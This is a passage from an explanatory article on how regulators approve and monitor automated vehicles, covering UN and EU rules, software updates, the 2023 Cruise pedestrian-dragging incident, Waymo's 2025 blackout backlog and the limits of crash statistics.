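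The rules rely mainly on the manufacturer's own evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* reproduces a session report in which the Japanese co-chair said that the rules depend more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also accept audits, install a data recorder, and test the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

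Manufacturers have to describe how the system responds to failures, for example with redundancy, a diverse second system or the removal of some functions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN drafters now use the term "mitigated risk condition" for what engineers usually call a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) lists a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared alongside this fallback condition. At that rate, a car needs about 112 metres to stop from 30 metres per second.

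Under the same proposal, the recorder would keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. These should help investigators reconstruct a crash, but a bad update could have changed an online learner's parameters hours earlier. Investigators would also need the saved parameters to find that update. A network with 100 million parameters takes up about 0.4 gigabytes, so saving every version at one update a second would fill about 1.4 terabytes an hour.

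Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has given the EU its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules require a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when it can't continue, and require manufacturers to monitor and report on vehicles in service. The EU has also endorsed the new UN rules, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

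### Software that changes after approval

An older UN rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates. The manufacturer must track software versions and work out whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. This process suits companies that release tested versions every few weeks, but not a car that updates its own controller while driving.

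The new UN rules don't yet settle the question. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in May 2026 the working group still listed "system updates and thresholds" and the practical side of in-service monitoring among its future work. In September, delegates were still discussing a revised guidance document.

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, when a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification. The Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to the vehicle rules, so this provision doesn't apply to cars directly. A vehicle authority could still take a similar approach by approving a fixed supervisor together with a defined learning procedure, including limits on the size of updates and on where the car may learn.

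A safety case for such a car would have to rest mostly on the supervisor, and the manufacturer would need evidence that the assumptions in the supervisor's safety proof hold in traffic. Retraining away from the car avoids this problem, which may be one reason the companies do it.

### When the fallback causes harm

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

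According to Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car responded as planned for that case by pulling out of traffic. After an impact with a person, it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software, and California suspended the company's permits for driverless operation.

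Pulling over is a sensible response to a scrape from another car, but here a misdiagnosis led to the wrong fallback. A supervisor that can't tell whether someone is under the car should probably keep the car still by default after any collision, even if that blocks a lane.

The fault would have been hard to find by driving. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ruling out even the higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 30 million miles without such a collision. Fault injection could have found the fault sooner if a test had included a person low on the ground in front of the car.

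On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

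A fallback that works for one car can therefore fail for a fleet. Suppose 40 workers can each answer two requests a minute, and 100 requests arrive every minute. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. The last car in the queue will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer, perhaps while blocking a fire engine. A test of one car at one dark junction would have shown only a short pause.

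Neither company attributed the problem to a controller that learned on the road. But online learning could make the second kind of failure harder to predict, because cars that had learned from different streets might request help in different situations.

### What crash statistics can show

Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, based on over 100 million driverless miles. If the comparison is fair, this is strong evidence that the complete service (including the car, its software, the remote workers and the choice of streets) is safer than human drivers where it operates.

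Critics question the comparison because human crash rates depend on the years, roads and kinds of driver in the sample. Robotaxis also drive some miles empty, and a crash with nobody inside is less likely to cause an injury. These problems could change the size of the reduction, but they probably don't explain all of a tenfold difference.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers in the United States average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect two or three deaths over 200 million miles. Even no deaths over that distance would be consistent with a true rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles, slightly worse than the human average.

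The software also changes while the miles are being counted. If a company drives 200 million miles with 20 successive releases, each release has driven only about 10 million miles on average. To pool the miles, the company must assume that the newest release is at least as safe as the older ones. If each car learned separately on the road, the company would have to make this assumption about every car at every moment.

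A crash rate also cannot isolate the supervisor's contribution. Suppose two fleets each have one serious crash in 10 million miles. In the first, the learned driver proposes one dangerous path over that distance, and the supervisor misses it. In the second, the driver proposes 100 and the supervisor stops 99. If the supervisors stopped working, the second fleet would become 100 times as dangerous, while the first would be no more dangerous than before.

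Separating the two requires a comparison with the supervisor switched off, which is possible in simulation. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes such a test of a learned planner with a rule-based fallback layer. The layer replaced a planned path if, for example, the path left the road or overlapped another vehicle's predicted position. With the layer on, collisions fell by 95% and close calls by 40%, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. None of the three companies' descriptions includes such a comparison.

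Passive driving can move risk to other people. If a robotaxi stops in a live lane and a van swerves around it into a cyclist, the robotaxi may not appear in the crash record. Neither does an ambulance delayed by a stopped car. Critics therefore want companies to count such stops as well as crashes. For a supervisor, the most useful record would show how long the car blocked the way and whether an intervention made it stop.

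Mobileye's founders also think that crash rates are not enough, for a different reason. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a driverless car should at least match the human crash rate, but that this rate includes drunk and distracted drivers. They would also require the car to avoid unreasonable risks, and the company to publish which risks it considers unreasonable. By that standard, a fleet with an excellent crash record could still fail if it repeats a reckless manoeuvre that has not yet hurt anyone.
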